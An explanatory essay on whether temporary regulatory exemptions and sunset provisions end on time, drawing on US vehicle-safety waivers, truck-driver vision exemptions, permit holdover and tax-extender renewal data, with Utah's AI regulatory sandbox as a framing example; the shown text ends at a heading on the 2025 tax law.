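# Do Temporary Regulatory Exemptions Become Permanent?

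## What makes an exemption temporary, and when has it become permanent?

A temporary exemption releases someone from a legal duty until a set date or event. Governments use them widely. Financial regulators let start-ups test products under relaxed rules, health agencies authorize medicines before the usual evidence is complete, environmental agencies suspend fuel standards after a storm, and legislatures write tax breaks with end dates. Utah now offers temporary exemptions to companies that develop or use artificial intelligence (AI), through a programme called the learning laboratory (Utah Legislature, 2024).

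People have long argued about whether temporary exemptions end on time, mostly by quoting proverbs. Milton Friedman usually gets credit for the remark in the title of Popik's *Nothing is so permanent as a temporary government program*, but Popik found Senator Wallace F. Bennett already calling it an "age-old Washington axiom" in 1964. If the axiom holds, a waiver from a safety rule is a slow repeal of that rule, and lawmakers should debate it as one. If it doesn't, a time limit is a fairly low-risk way to try something out. Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by "temporary", "ended" and "permanent".

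In a hypothetical case, a law requires a licensed inspector to test every batch of milk before it leaves a dairy. One dairy wants to use an automatic sensor instead, and the food agency allows this from 1 January to 31 December. Every other dairy still needs the inspector, and this one will need the inspector again the following January unless somebody acts.

An exemption is temporary if it ends unless someone extends it. Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent statutes differ formally only in this default. A permanent law continues until the legislature repeals it, and a temporary one ends unless the legislature extends it. Because the legislature can do either, an end date doesn't predict how long an exemption will last, but it means that those who want to keep the exemption have to act.

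The dairy's release is also a waiver, meaning an exemption that an official grants to an applicant or group under a legal power to do so. A tax break with an end date is a temporary exemption but not a waiver, because the legislature gives it directly to everyone who qualifies. An AI safety waiver is a temporary exemption that frees an AI developer or user from a rule meant to limit harm. These meanings are more useful here than the narrower ones in *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, which uses "waiver" only when Congress expressly gave the power and "exemption" when the power is implied.

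If the agency supervises the dairy's trial and relaxes some rules while it lasts, the arrangement is a regulatory sandbox. *Legal enclaves as a test environment for innovative products* (Philipsen, Stamhuis and de Jong, 2021) distinguishes sandboxes, in which a regulator adjusts how it enforces existing rules, from statutory experiments, in which a statute lets the government depart from them. Both give a few firms a different legal regime for a limited time and are supposed to help the government decide what the eventual rule should be. Most sandbox regulators admit firms one by one, but Australia's financial regulator offered a twelve-month class waiver to any firm that met the conditions and reported to it.

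### Three time limits

The dairy's twelve months are only one of several time limits. Suppose the programme that lets the agency grant sensor waivers closes after three years, and the statute behind it contains a sunset clause that takes effect after five. A sunset clause ends a law, programme or exemption on a set date unless someone acts to continue it. The statute may also require a sunset review, an assessment before that date of whether the measure should continue.

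"The exemption expires after a year" and "the exemption can last three years" can both be true. If the dairy may renew its twelve-month waiver, the waiver can run for as long as the programme does, and longer if the legislature extends the programme. A waiver that the agency grants on the programme's last day may also outlast the programme, depending on the drafting. A hard cap limits repeated renewals by setting a maximum total duration that no renewal under the same law may exceed.

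Utah's AI law has limits at more than one of these levels. Under section 13-72-305 of the Utah Code (2024), a company's agreement with the state lasts at most twelve months. The company may ask for a single twelve-month extension, at least thirty days before the agreement runs out, and the state office has to decide before it does. That is a hard cap of 24 months on the single waiver. The programme depends on the wider Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which the legislature's *Repeal dates* (2025) schedules for repeal on 1 July 2027. But the legislature had already moved that date once: *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) did nothing except extend it. So in the same scheme the participant faced a firm limit while the law's own end date slid. (H.B. 320, a bill of 2026, has since amended parts of the Act.)

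Some waivers have no end date, so they were never temporary. ACUS advises agencies to announce how long each waiver lasts, even when it lasts indefinitely.

### What can happen at the end date

A waiver set to end on 31 December lapses if nobody acts by then, and inspections resume. Congress let its ten-year ban on certain assault weapons expire this way in 2004, despite proposals to make it permanent.

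The agency may instead renew the dairy's waiver for another limited period, but one renewal does not guarantee the next. Gersen cites a Maryland law on colonial rents that the assembly passed in 1717 and re-enacted repeatedly until the lower house refused to renew it in 1733.

Holdover, in which a waiver stays in effect past its end date while a renewal application is pending, is easy to miss. If the dairy applies for renewal in November and the agency has not answered when the waiver expires at New Year, some laws, but not all, let the dairy keep using its sensor while it waits. Under those laws, an agency can extend a waiver just by being slow, without deciding to renew it.

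Codification makes the waiver unnecessary because the agency or the legislature rewrites the milk rule to let any dairy use an approved sensor. An official may also revoke the waiver early, say in June, after the sensor misses a contaminated batch. Among statutes, early endings seem to be rare when the term is short. Gersen plausibly argues that opponents who can block a renewal next year have little reason to spend effort on a repeal this year. Congress did, however, repeal the first federal bankruptcy act, passed in 1800 with a five-year term, after three years.

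### Permanent in law and permanent in practice

An exemption is permanent in law once it has no end date. ACUS's *Temporary Rules* (2025) describes permanent rules as those that stay in force indefinitely unless an agency modifies or revokes them. Codifying an exemption makes it permanent in this sense, and so does a grandfather clause, which lets existing holders carry on after a scheme has closed to everyone else. Renewal and holdover do not, however many times they happen.

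A dairy whose exemption has been renewed twelve times has not paid an inspector for more than a decade, and its customers drink the same milk as they would if the rule had been repealed. Gersen notes that a chain of one-year statutes can produce exactly the same policy as one permanent statute. Such an exemption is permanent in practice. The usual American example is the federal research tax credit, which Congress kept extending for decades before making it permanent. No particular number of renewals makes an exemption permanent. A reasonable sign is that it has outlasted its original reason, as when a waiver for a one-year sensor trial is still running five years after the trial finished.

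Codification raises a different difficulty because it may be the outcome everyone hoped for. If the sensor proves as good as the inspector, it makes sense to change the rule for all dairies, since keeping one dairy on an endless waiver would be unfair to the rest. ACUS recommends that an agency consider revising a regulation once it has approved many similar waivers.

A federal vision waiver for truck and bus drivers shows how hard the judgement can be. In 1992 the Federal Highway Administration began to waive the rule that drivers in interstate commerce must see adequately with each eye. The purpose was to gather data for a later rule, according to a 2021 proposal by its successor in this field, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA). The Highway Administration admitted 2,686 drivers, all with three years' experience and good records. In 1994 a federal appeals court vacated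 the programme because the agency's finding that it was safe lacked empirical support. The agency issued a new determination, kept the programme going until March 1996, and then let the remaining waiver holders keep driving under a grandfather clause.

A second programme of renewable exemptions took over. An FMCSA notice of January 2021 still listed drivers under docket numbers from 1998, and another that October renewed 156 exemptions in one batch. FMCSA's *Qualifications of Drivers; Vision Standard* (2022) then added an alternative standard to the regulations, so the 1,967 exemption holders no longer had to apply for exemptions. After a transition year, the old exemptions became void, as did the certificates of roughly 1,800 grandfathered drivers.

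The trial lasted a long time, thirty years, but codification was a possible result from the start. It is less clear whether the trial justified codification. The American College of Occupational and Environmental Medicine objected that the agency had picked the drivers carefully and watched them closely, so their record could not show how drivers in general would perform. The new standard replaced the requirement of three years' experience with a road test for newcomers. FMCSA replied that if poor sight in one eye made driving dangerous, some sign of it would have appeared in thirty years, even among good drivers, and that the new standard requires a yearly examination by an eye specialist. This reply addresses the concern about eyesight better than the concern about selection, because a trial that admitted no inexperienced drivers cannot show how they would perform. The same problem would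 arise if an AI company passed a supervised trial with hand-picked users.

### Measuring the tendency

The basic quantity is the continuation rate, *r*, the share of exemptions reaching a renewal decision that are continued. Each exemption has to get through every decision in turn, so the share that survives *n* of them is a product:

S(n) = r1 × r2 × ... × rn

Here r1 is the rate at the first decision, r2 the rate at the second among those that passed the first, and so on. If every rate is the same, the formula becomes *r*ⁿ. A rate of 90 per cent leaves about 66 per cent after four decisions (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and about 19 per cent after sixteen.

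| Continuation rate per decision | Surviving 4 decisions | Surviving 8 | Surviving 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 75% | 32% | 10% | 1% |

An agency that grants 90 per cent of renewals still ends most of its exemptions eventually. How soon depends on the length of the term. Over sixteen years, a four-year waiver comes up for renewal four times and a one-year waiver sixteen times. At the same 90 per cent rate, about two-thirds of the four-year waivers would survive, but fewer than one-fifth of the one-year waivers would. The rate may not stay the same, because an agency facing sixteen applications may read each one less carefully. Even with annual decisions at 90 per cent, a twelve-month waiver lasts ten years on average.

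The continuation rate also affects how much a holder would gain from permanence. Gersen values a certain, endless benefit of *v* a year at v/(1 − δ), where δ is what a pound next year is worth today. If the benefit continues each year only with probability *r*, the value is v/(1 − δr). With δ at 0.95, a permanent release is worth 20 times the yearly benefit, an annual waiver with a 90 per cent continuation rate about 7 times, and one with a 99 per cent rate about 17 times. At 99 per cent, the dairy's waiver is therefore already worth most of what a permanent release would be.

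*r* may not stay constant. Anthony Downs thought in 1967 that government bureaus became less likely to die as they aged. Carpenter and Lewis, in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), argue instead that politicians close an agency only after learning how it performs, so the risk of closure need not fall steadily with age. By that reasoning, the dairy's exemption would be most likely to end at the decision made when the sensor data come in.

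Renewal rates can also rise with age even if no individual exemption becomes more likely to be renewed. Suppose that, of 100 waivers, 50 are certain to be renewed every time and 50 have a 50 per cent chance each time. The first decision renews 75. The second renews about 83 per cent of those left and the third 90 per cent, because the waivers less likely to be renewed gradually drop out. Someone who looked only at old waivers would therefore underestimate how often agencies refuse renewal.

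### The denominator problem

The usual evidence for the proverb has that flaw in a stronger form, because it includes only measures that survived. The Adam Smith Institute's *Nothing is so permanent as a temporary government program* supports Friedman with Britain's income tax, which began as a way to pay for the war against Napoleon, and with a German tax on champagne corks that supposedly outlived the fleet it paid for. The income tax did survive, but calculating how often temporary measures become permanent also requires a count of all the temporary measures adopted, including those that expired unnoticed.

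Research on government agencies went through the same correction. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study found that only 27 of 421 American agencies had ended. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, points out that the sample left out the short-lived agencies, those created after 1923 and closed before 1973. Of the 426 agencies in his own sample, which were founded between 1946 and 1997 and listed in the government's own manual, 251 had ended by the close of that period (59 per cent, though the article prints 62). In his first model, agencies designed as temporary had about 3.7 times the yearly risk of termination of other agencies. His rates do not apply to exemptions, but a study of exemptions could easily repeat the sampling error. Counts of temporary measures themselves remain scarce, though Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation,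 Better Regulation*, found that most of the temporary Israeli laws he studied had expired.

A fair count would therefore start from a full register of grants and follow each one forward, including those whose holders never asked for renewal. If 100 waivers reach their end date, 60 holders apply and 54 succeed, the continuation rate is 90 per cent of applicants but 54 per cent of waivers. If those rates held over four decisions, 66 per cent would survive by the first measure and 9 per cent by the second. Exemptions still running when the count stops, which statisticians call censored, need separate treatment because nobody yet knows how they will end.

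The count also needs a fixed unit and a rule about successors. Counting programmes would record the first truck-driver programme as ended in 1996, but counting drivers would show that people kept driving under the grandfather clause. Lewis counted an agency as dead if it had lost its name, location and old functions, even if its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere. Libgober (2020) considers such choices the main difficulty in the debate over agency survival. The natural test for an exemption is whether its holder has to obey the original rule again. If the dairy's waiver lapses and a new programme excuses it from the inspector the next morning, the exemption has continued.

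Counting exemptions without considering their importance may bias the result in the other direction. Gersen quotes Guido Calabresi's complaint that state sunset laws had abolished only trivial regulations, which legislators would probably have repealed anyway. If a hundred waivers for village dairies expired and one survived for the company that bottles half the country's milk, nearly all the waivers would count as temporary, so a count should also include how much activity each exemption covered.

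## Why would a time limit fail, or hold?

When an exemption has an end date, the people who want to keep it have to seek its renewal. Suppose the milk waiver saves the dairy £100,000 a year and exposes each of its million customers to a risk that they would pay 20p a year to avoid. The waiver then does £200,000 of harm a year for £100,000 of benefit, so it ought to end. But nobody writes to the food agency over 20p, and most customers have never heard of the waiver. The dairy keeps track of the renewal date because, at a 90 per cent continuation rate, each renewal is worth nearly £700,000 to it, counting the further renewals likely to follow.

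This imbalance between an organised few and a scattered many is central to *Lasting Legislation* (Kysar, 2011), a critique of temporary statutes. For example, in 2024 thirteen small firms that fit out tour buses for entertainers asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, to renew an exemption that let them install lap belts without shoulder belts at side-facing seats. According to NHTSA's *Grant of Petitions for Renewal of Temporary Exemptions From Shoulder Belt Requirement* (2025), the agency received six comments, all in favour and none from passengers. Five came from the applicants or their affiliates and the sixth from their trade association, the American Bus Association. The association had also drafted a letter of support for companies to send, with a blank for the company's name (*EMC Renewal 3 Point Seatbelt Petition to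 NHTSA Template Comments 2024*, 2024).

### Why ending gets harder with time

A time limit can fail because holders adapt to the exemption. A dairy with a one-year waiver might let its inspector go and rebuild its bottling line around a sensor. If going back would then cost £300,000, the dairy can plead a hardship at the end of the year that the waiver itself created.

The federal vehicle rules require only some applicants to plan for compliance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, *Temporary Exemption from Motor Vehicle Safety and Bumper Standards*, a manufacturer that claims economic hardship must describe the steps it will take during the exemption and estimate when it will comply fully. A manufacturer that says its vehicle is just as safe without the required feature need only state whether it intends to comply when the exemption ends. The coach builders applied on the safety ground,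 and each told the agency that it expected to ask for another renewal.

Exemptions often come up for renewal without anyone having collected evidence on whether they have done harm. Under the vehicle rules, a renewal application on the equal-safety ground must add only the number of exempted vehicles sold, not crash or injury records. The coach builders used the lack of evidence to argue for renewal, pointing out that NHTSA had no research to justify shoulder belts on these seats. They had a point, since NHTSA itself thought the belts had limited value there and Australia prohibits them. Still, few such buses exist, so a few years without a known injury would prove little either way.

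Officials also tend to risk more blame for ending a waiver than for renewing it. If the food agency lets the waiver end, deliveries may stop on a known date, and the dairy will blame the agency. If the agency renews it, a batch may never be contaminated, and even if one is, people may not trace it to the waiver. An official who wants to protect public health and avoid blame will tend to renew. After a recent poisoning, the same official would tend to let the waiver end. Gersen quotes a congressional aide on the pressure a committee faced as the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, neared expiry. "We are not the masters of our own fates," the aide said, adding that a whole industry was waiting.

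Elected politicians may have another reason to keep renewing an exemption instead of making it permanent. Campaign-finance law limits what a donor can give at one time, so a benefit that comes up for renewal every year can bring in more contributions than one granted once. Kysar quotes a lobbyist who valued temporary tax provisions because they guaranteed "someone who will help pay the mortgage", and a member of Congress who was asked why the provisions were not permanent and answered, "I'd lose all my friends!" Two anecdotes about tax don't establish how common this is. The incentive also depends on a real chance of expiry, because donors would give little for a renewal that was certain. And it applies more to legislatures than to agencies, whose staff do not collect campaign contributions.

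### How a slow agency extends an exemption

A holdover rule can keep an exemption in force past its expiry date before the agency has agreed to renew it. Under section 558(c) of title 5 of the U.S. Code (2017), if the holder has filed a timely and sufficient renewal application, a licence for a continuing activity does not expire until the agency makes a final decision. Federal administrative law defines "license" broadly enough to include a statutory exemption. The Maine Legislature, in *Expiration*, adopted the same rule for state licences in 1977. The purpose is reasonable, since a firm that applied on time should not have to shut because an official was slow.

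Under section 555.8(e) of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a manufacturer that applies to renew a vehicle-safety exemption at least 60 days before it ends keeps the exemption until NHTSA grants or denies renewal. The coach builders received theirs on 1 June 2022 for two years, the longest term allowed on the ground they used, and applied in time to renew. NHTSA did not ask for public comment until 2 July 2024, a month after the end date, and granted the renewals on 18 July 2025. The firms could therefore keep building buses for 412 days after the two-year term ended, without a renewal.

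The agency dated the new two-year term from 1 June 2024, so more than half of it had passed by the time of the decision. Backdating kept the delay from adding an extra year to the total. But it also put the next end date within eleven months of the decision, and a firm that applied again by early April 2026 could start another holdover.

Holdover reverses the default that makes an exemption temporary, because an exemption with a renewal application pending continues past its end date unless an official acts. The holder then has no reason to hurry the agency. An official with doubts can avoid blame for ending the exemption by leaving the application undecided, and an opponent has no renewal decision to challenge. NHTSA can terminate an exemption that no longer serves the public interest, and anyone may petition for this, but someone still has to act. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and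 Enhanced Application Instructions* (2026) restates the holdover rule in a programme that also covers vehicles driven by automated systems. Vehicles built under an exemption stay exempt for life, so even a refusal would stop only further production.

Water-pollution permits, which are licences rather than exemptions, give some idea of how common holdover can become. They last at most five years, but according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a holder who files a complete application 180 days before expiry keeps the old permit if the regulator is late. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that, by the agency's count, 22 per cent of permits had expired nationally and 81 per cent in Colorado. EPA's *FY 2024 End of Year NPDES Individual State-Issued Existing Permit Backlog* (2024) put Indiana at under 1 per cent and South Carolina at 67 per cent. These states share the same five-year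 limit, so much of the difference probably comes from how quickly their agencies work. Oregon DEQ's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) reported that 54 per cent of the state's permits were in holdover in October 2025, even after five years of reducing the backlog. An exemption held over in this way would leave its holder free of the rule, without even the old limits that still bind a permit holder.

### Does a second decision bring second thoughts?

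If legislators do make a second decision, it may be better than the first, which is Gersen's main argument for temporary laws. A legislature acting on something new is quite likely to be wrong, and a decision three years later can draw on what happened in between. Firms usually know more than legislators do, but a firm that misled them the first time has to return for renewal, and they can punish it then. Venture capitalists similarly release money in stages and keep the option to stop investing.

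An end date also gives a law's opponents more bargaining power, because they need only block renewal rather than assemble a majority for repeal. Alexander Hamilton defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding partly by arguing that each new vote would let the opposition rouse the public.

Kysar doubts most of this. Legislators who learn something can amend a permanent law too, as Congress did in 2008 when it lifted a ban on travel by HIV-positive foreigners that it had enacted in 1993. (That took fifteen years, though, and a sunset clause might have forced the question sooner.) She also thinks legislators who meet the same lobbyists at every renewal are likely to end up working for them. A renewal that attracts a lot of attention in Congress may only reflect heavy lobbying.

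So repeated meetings keep firms honest on one account and help them capture legislators on the other. Which happens probably depends on whether anyone besides the firm can check its claims. If the food agency tests the dairy's milk itself, exaggerated claims in the first application will count against the dairy in the second. If all the data come from the dairy, it can exaggerate again at each renewal.

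Gersen and Kysar are closer on supervised trials of a new technology than their general positions suggest, because each concedes a good deal. Gersen accepts that legislators may ignore what they learn, and cites a hiring tax credit that Congress extended despite extensive evidence that it hardly affected hiring. He also warns that firms behave differently under a law they expect to end, which distorts the data. Kysar objects most strongly to laws that Congress made temporary for budget reasons, and less to temporary laws for emergencies and experiments.

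One of Gersen's arguments does not apply well to safety exemptions, because they loosen restrictions. He expects people to overestimate new risks, so that a temporary restriction gives a panic time to pass. Kysar's reply, that people tolerate risks they already bear, seems stronger here. Once a hazardous product is in general use, people may see the rule against it as the threat. Her examples are lead, asbestos and cigarettes, which lawmakers took decades to regulate. Similarly, after a few years of sensor-tested milk, people may see inspection as the new and costly measure.

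### Three legislators on a line

In *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (2015), tax law scholar Jason Oh argues that renewal depends less on what legislators learn than on whether the key legislators prefer the temporary measure or the permanent policy that applies if it expires.

Suppose milk policy runs on a scale from 0 (no testing) to 10 (an inspector for every batch), with the permanent rule at 10 and the exemption at 4. Ann's ideal policy is 2, Ben's is 6 and Cara's is 9, and each votes for whichever available policy is closer to that ideal. Ann is 2 points from the exemption and 8 from the rule, and Ben is 2 points from the exemption and 4 from the rule, so both vote to renew. Cara is 5 points from the exemption and 1 from the rule, so she votes against. The exemption continues by two votes to one.

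The dividing line is at 7, halfway between the two policies. Ben is on the lenient side, so he will vote to renew the exemption even without being lobbied, although he thinks it is too lax. He faces the same choice at each end date as he did at the start, so the exemption continues until something changes the votes.

Suppose an election replaces Ben with Bea, whose ideal is 8. She is 4 points from the exemption and 2 from the rule, so she and Cara let the exemption lapse. But they would also have repealed a permanent exemption, so under majority voting the end date saves them only some effort. The end date matters much more if all three must agree, as when two chambers and a president each have a veto.

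| Middle legislator's ideal | Votes needed to renew or repeal | Temporary exemption | Permanent exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (Ben) | Two of three | Continues | Continues |
| 8 (Bea) | Two of three | Ends | Ends |
| 6 (Ben) | All three | Ends, because Cara refuses renewal | Continues, because Ann refuses repeal |
| 8 (Bea) | All three | Ends | Continues |

If everyone has a veto and Cara now opposes the exemption, it could have passed only if someone more lenient held her seat at the time or she has since changed her mind. An end date therefore has the most effect when many people can veto the exemption's renewal and at least one of them has turned against it.

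The severity of the permanent rule also matters. If it required an inspector for only some batches and stood at 7, the dividing line would fall to 5.5 and Ben would let the exemption lapse. Legislators can more easily return to a moderate rule than to one they find excessive. The coach builders benefited from something similar inside an agency. NHTSA had proposed to let manufacturers choose either belt, but Congress then required shoulder belts by statute. The agency wrote the rule Congress wanted and said in the same document that it would be receptive to exemption requests. It preferred the exemption to the rule and could not change the statute, so renewal was likely no matter who wrote in.

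The arguments about information and lobbying fit on the same line. Suppose Bea first believed that the sensor gave protection worth 7. She would have been 1 point from the exemption and voted for it. If a trial showed that the protection was actually worth 4, she would change her vote, but Ann would not. If the dairy's support were worth 3 points to Bea, however, it would outweigh what she had learned, and she would still vote to renew. Information and money both mainly affect the votes of legislators near the dividing line.

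Real votes are more complicated. Ben could propose an amendment. Kysar also notes that members attach their own projects to bills that renew many tax breaks at once, so Cara might accept the milk exemption to get something else in the bill.

### What makes a limit hold

One official can often renew a waiver, but extending a time limit in a federal statute requires both chambers of Congress and the president, or a supermajority in each chamber to override a veto. The statutory limit should therefore be harder to extend, unless legislators bundle the renewal with measures they cannot refuse.

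Opponents who are already organised can use those vetoes effectively. The federal assault weapons ban lapsed in 2004 after the National Rifle Association lobbied against it in an election year. But that ban restricted a well-organised group, whereas with an exemption the organised group usually benefits and wants to keep it. The likely opponents of an exemption are rivals that still pay to comply and people who sell compliance services, such as the milk inspectors. Rivals may stop opposing an exemption because they can ask for the same one. One coach builder obtained the seat-belt exemption in 2019, thirteen more did in 2022, and two others have since. The inspectors don't have that option, so they are likely to keep opposing an exemption for longer.

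A change of government can also help a time limit hold. Kysar cites psychological research suggesting that people who set up a programme keep believing in it because they would otherwise have to defend having started it. Their successors have less to defend, so they are likely to take a fresh look. But a new government may dislike the underlying rule even more than the old one did, and so keep the exemption.

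An exemption is easier to oppose when its harm is visible. A safety exemption may cause no visible harm until an accident, when the harm may be large. Some exemptions can end without opposition because their holders no longer want them. For example, a dairy that has a waiver only because a flood keeps the inspector away loses little if the waiver ends when the road reopens, and it may not apply again.

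These mechanisms lead to different predictions:

| Mechanism | Exemptions should continue when | Exemptions should end when |
|---|---|---|
| New information (Gersen) | Results are good | Independent evidence shows harm, even if holders lobby hard |
| Lobbying (Kysar) | A few holders gain a lot, whatever the evidence | Holders are scattered or face organised opponents |
| Legislators' preferences (Oh) | The people who must agree like the permanent rule even less | An election or a new veto changes that comparison |
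| Reliance | Going back to the rule is expensive | Holders can easily comply again |
| Holdover | Holders apply on time and the agency is slow | The exemption ends on its date even if an application is pending |

The seat-belt renewal fits almost every row, so it cannot show which mechanism mattered most. A better test would be an exemption with well-organised holders, clear evidence of harm and the same decision-makers as before. If it ended, that would favour Gersen's explanation, and if it continued, that would favour Kysar's. If an exemption ended when control of the legislature changed, with no new evidence and no change in the lobbying, that would favour Oh's.

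## How often has Congress let temporary tax breaks end?

The US Congress gives many tax breaks an end date and then renews them in batches, often after they have expired. These provisions, known as tax extenders, have included a credit for company research, a deduction for college tuition and faster write-offs for racehorses. Sherlock (2022) counted 20 extender laws between 1988 and 2020 in *Expired and Expiring Temporary Tax Provisions (Including “Tax Extenders”)*, written for the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service.

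Temporary tax breaks are good evidence because the Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the cost of tax bills, lists the federal tax provisions due to expire, whether or not Congress later renews them. A count can therefore include every provision that reached its end date, even those Congress let expire.

Congress often revives tax breaks that have lapsed. In February 2018 it renewed nearly all the provisions that had expired at the end of 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service, most of these renewals ran only to the end of 2017, so the provisions had already expired again when the renewal became law. Taxpayers could still claim them for 2017. Sherlock points out that a retroactive tax break can be a windfall, because it pays people for decisions they have already made.

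### The research credit

In 1981, Congress created the research tax credit for companies that increased their research spending and set it to expire at the end of 1985. It then extended the credit 16 times before making it permanent in December 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions that Expired in 2014 (“Tax Extenders”)*. The extensions averaged less than two years. The only period for which companies never received the credit was the twelve months from July 1995.

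With a 90 per cent chance of continuation at each of those 17 decisions, the research credit would have had about a 17 per cent chance of surviving them all. It was probably much safer than its end dates suggested. But people cite the credit because it lasted, so it is weak evidence about the other extenders.

### Six rounds of renewal

The table shows what Congress did with each of six batches of provisions at the next opportunity. The numbers come from comparing successive lists, including those in the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions that Expired in 2016 (“Tax Extenders”)* and Sherlock's *Tax Provisions Expiring in 2020 (“Tax Extenders”)* (2020).

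| Due to end | Provisions | Extended | Made permanent | Not renewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2014 | 52 | 33 | 19 | 0 |
| End of 2016 | 34 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| End of 2017 | 28 | 25 | 0 | 3 |
| End of 2020 | 33 | 26 | 4 | 3 |
| End of 2021 (earlier extenders only) | 18 | 7 | 1 | 10 |
| End of 2025 (those extended for five years in 2020) | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

Congress continued a provision in 152 of these 175 decisions, or 87 per cent. Many provisions appear more than once, so the decisions cover fewer than 175 separate provisions. A couple of the provisions are temporary taxes that Congress renews in the same bills, such as a levy on oil that pays for cleaning up spills.

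The continuation rate fell from 100 per cent in the first round to about 40 per cent in the last two. One likely reason is that Congress had already made the best-supported provisions permanent, which left fewer powerful supporters to push for renewing the rest. The research credit alone had an official ten-year cost of $113.2 billion when it became permanent in 2015. None of the business provisions that expired at the end of 2016 would have cost more than about $3 billion to make permanent.

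The perfect renewal rate in the first row also overstates how often Congress renews temporary tax breaks, because the 52 provisions had already survived earlier cuts. An extender law in January 2013 left out at least seven established tax breaks, including ethanol fuel incentives with origins in 1978. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had found that the ethanol credits duplicated a separate rule requiring renewable fuel and did not increase consumption. Another extender law, in December 2014, left out three more provisions, though Congress revived one of them, a credit for electric motorcycles, a year later.

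The ethanol case suggests that evidence can influence Congress's decisions, but Congress rarely looked for any. Rosanne Altshuler, a tax scholar, told a Senate committee in 2012 that "no real systematic review ever occurs" and that Congress usually passed the extenders as a single package.

By contrast, Congress has let several emergency tax breaks expire. Besides the 18 earlier extenders, the tax breaks due to expire at the end of 2021 were mostly pandemic relief. One of the largest, a one-year expansion of the child tax credit that cost $109.5 billion, ended on schedule, as did an increase in the credit for low-paid workers without children. Congress also let a payroll tax cut expire after the 2008 financial crisis, but it repeatedly renewed a tax exclusion for forgiven mortgage debt from the same period, keeping it in force until the end of 2025.

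Parents and low-paid workers are numerous but less well organised than an industry, so the end of their credits fits Kysar's account of lobbying. But Congress may also have let the credits end because renewing the child credit would have been very expensive and the emergency had eased.

### What became of the 52

In December 2015 Congress extended all 52 provisions that had expired at the end of 2014. It made 19 permanent and extended five to the end of 2019 and the other 28 to the end of 2016. As of mid-January 2026, 25 of the 52 were permanent and the other 27 had ended or were due to end by 30 June.

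| Outcome | Provisions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 25 | Research credit, deduction for teachers' classroom expenses |
| Not renewed | 12 | Credit for hiring disadvantaged workers, racehorse write-offs |
| Replaced by another tax break or covered by a general one | 7 | Tuition deduction, biodiesel credits |
| Ended early by the 2025 tax law | 5 | Credits for home insulation and vehicle chargers |
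| Lost their purpose when Congress changed the underlying tax rule | 3 | A production deduction for Puerto Rico |

(The count treats two small energy provisions as ended because they disappear from the lists after 2020.)

So about half of a group that Congress had renewed in full in 2015 was gone a decade later. But other tax provisions replaced seven of the 27 that ended. The tuition deduction, which dated from 2001, expired for good at the end of 2020, but Congress replaced it by letting more families claim an existing education credit. Film studios lost their special write-off at the end of 2025, but a general rule now lets them deduct production costs immediately. Counting those seven provisions as continuing would put the surviving share at about three-fifths.

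Three of the provisions ended because the tax rules they modified no longer existed. Puerto Rico's production deduction, for instance, extended a national deduction that Congress repealed in 2017. A safety waiver would end the same way if the legislature abolished the safety rule, but supporters of the rule would not want that outcome.

All 12 energy provisions ended, while 25 of the other 40 became permanent. A Democratic Congress extended several of the energy credits to 2032 in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, and a Republican Congress cut them short three years later. This fits Oh's prediction that exemptions end when an election changes who decides. The scheduled end date had little effect, since Congress passed a law to stop the credits years before they were due to expire.

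Congress had made one of the twelve, a deduction for energy-efficient commercial buildings, permanent in 2020. The 2025 law ended it for projects begun after June 2026, less than six years after it became permanent. By comparison, the research credit had lasted 34 years as a temporary provision.

### Why a short extension looks cheap

Many tax breaks have end dates for budgetary reasons that have little to do with testing whether the breaks work. In its official forecasts, the Congressional Budget Office assumes that temporary tax cuts will expire on schedule, so an extension counts as a cost only for the years it covers.

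Suppose a tax break costs $1 billion a year. Over the usual ten-year budget period, a permanent version has an official cost of about $10 billion and a one-year version about $1 billion. Congress can renew the one-year version nine times for the same total of $10 billion, but the official cost of each bill will be only about $1 billion. In 2015, a two-year extension of the deduction for mortgage insurance premiums had an official cost of $2.3 billion. A later estimate put the cost of a permanent extension at $12.7 billion over ten years.

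The difference is greater for tax breaks that mainly change when a company pays. Bonus depreciation lets a company deduct much of the price of new equipment at once instead of over several years. The company pays less tax now and more later, when it has fewer deductions left. A one-year extension in 2014 reduced revenue by $45.3 billion in 2015 but by only $1.2 billion over ten years, because companies would pay most of the money back within that period. A permanent version would let companies take early deductions on new equipment every year, so its estimated ten-year cost was $223.6 billion.

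Congress's procedures strengthen the incentive to make tax cuts temporary. When members have to cover the cost of a tax cut, a short one is easier to pay for. Budget reconciliation also allows the Senate to pass a bill by simple majority, but it restricts measures that would increase deficits after the budget period. To comply, Congress set many of the individual tax cuts in its 2017 tax law to expire at the end of 2025.

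Defenders of sunset clauses think this accounting can restrain spending. Each renewal makes Congress consider the cost again and may force it to find the money again. A permanent tax break needs no further vote, and its cost after the tenth year never appears in the official estimate. Kysar doubts that sunset clauses restrain spending, because Congress can waive its own budget rules when a popular provision comes up for renewal. A low official cost also makes a tax break easier to pass, so sunset clauses may lead to more tax breaks. If Congress chooses an end date to meet a revenue target, the date is not evidence of when the policy should end.

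The 2017 tax cuts turned out much as Kysar would have expected. Early in 2025, extending the law's expiring provisions was estimated to cost about $4 trillion over ten years, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Congressional Research Service Updates Its Report on the Expiring Provisions of the TCJA*. Accounting for that cost should have restrained Congress, but Senate Republicans measured their bill against a baseline that assumed the cuts would continue anyway, which removed most of the cost of extending them from their figures.

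### The 2025 tax law

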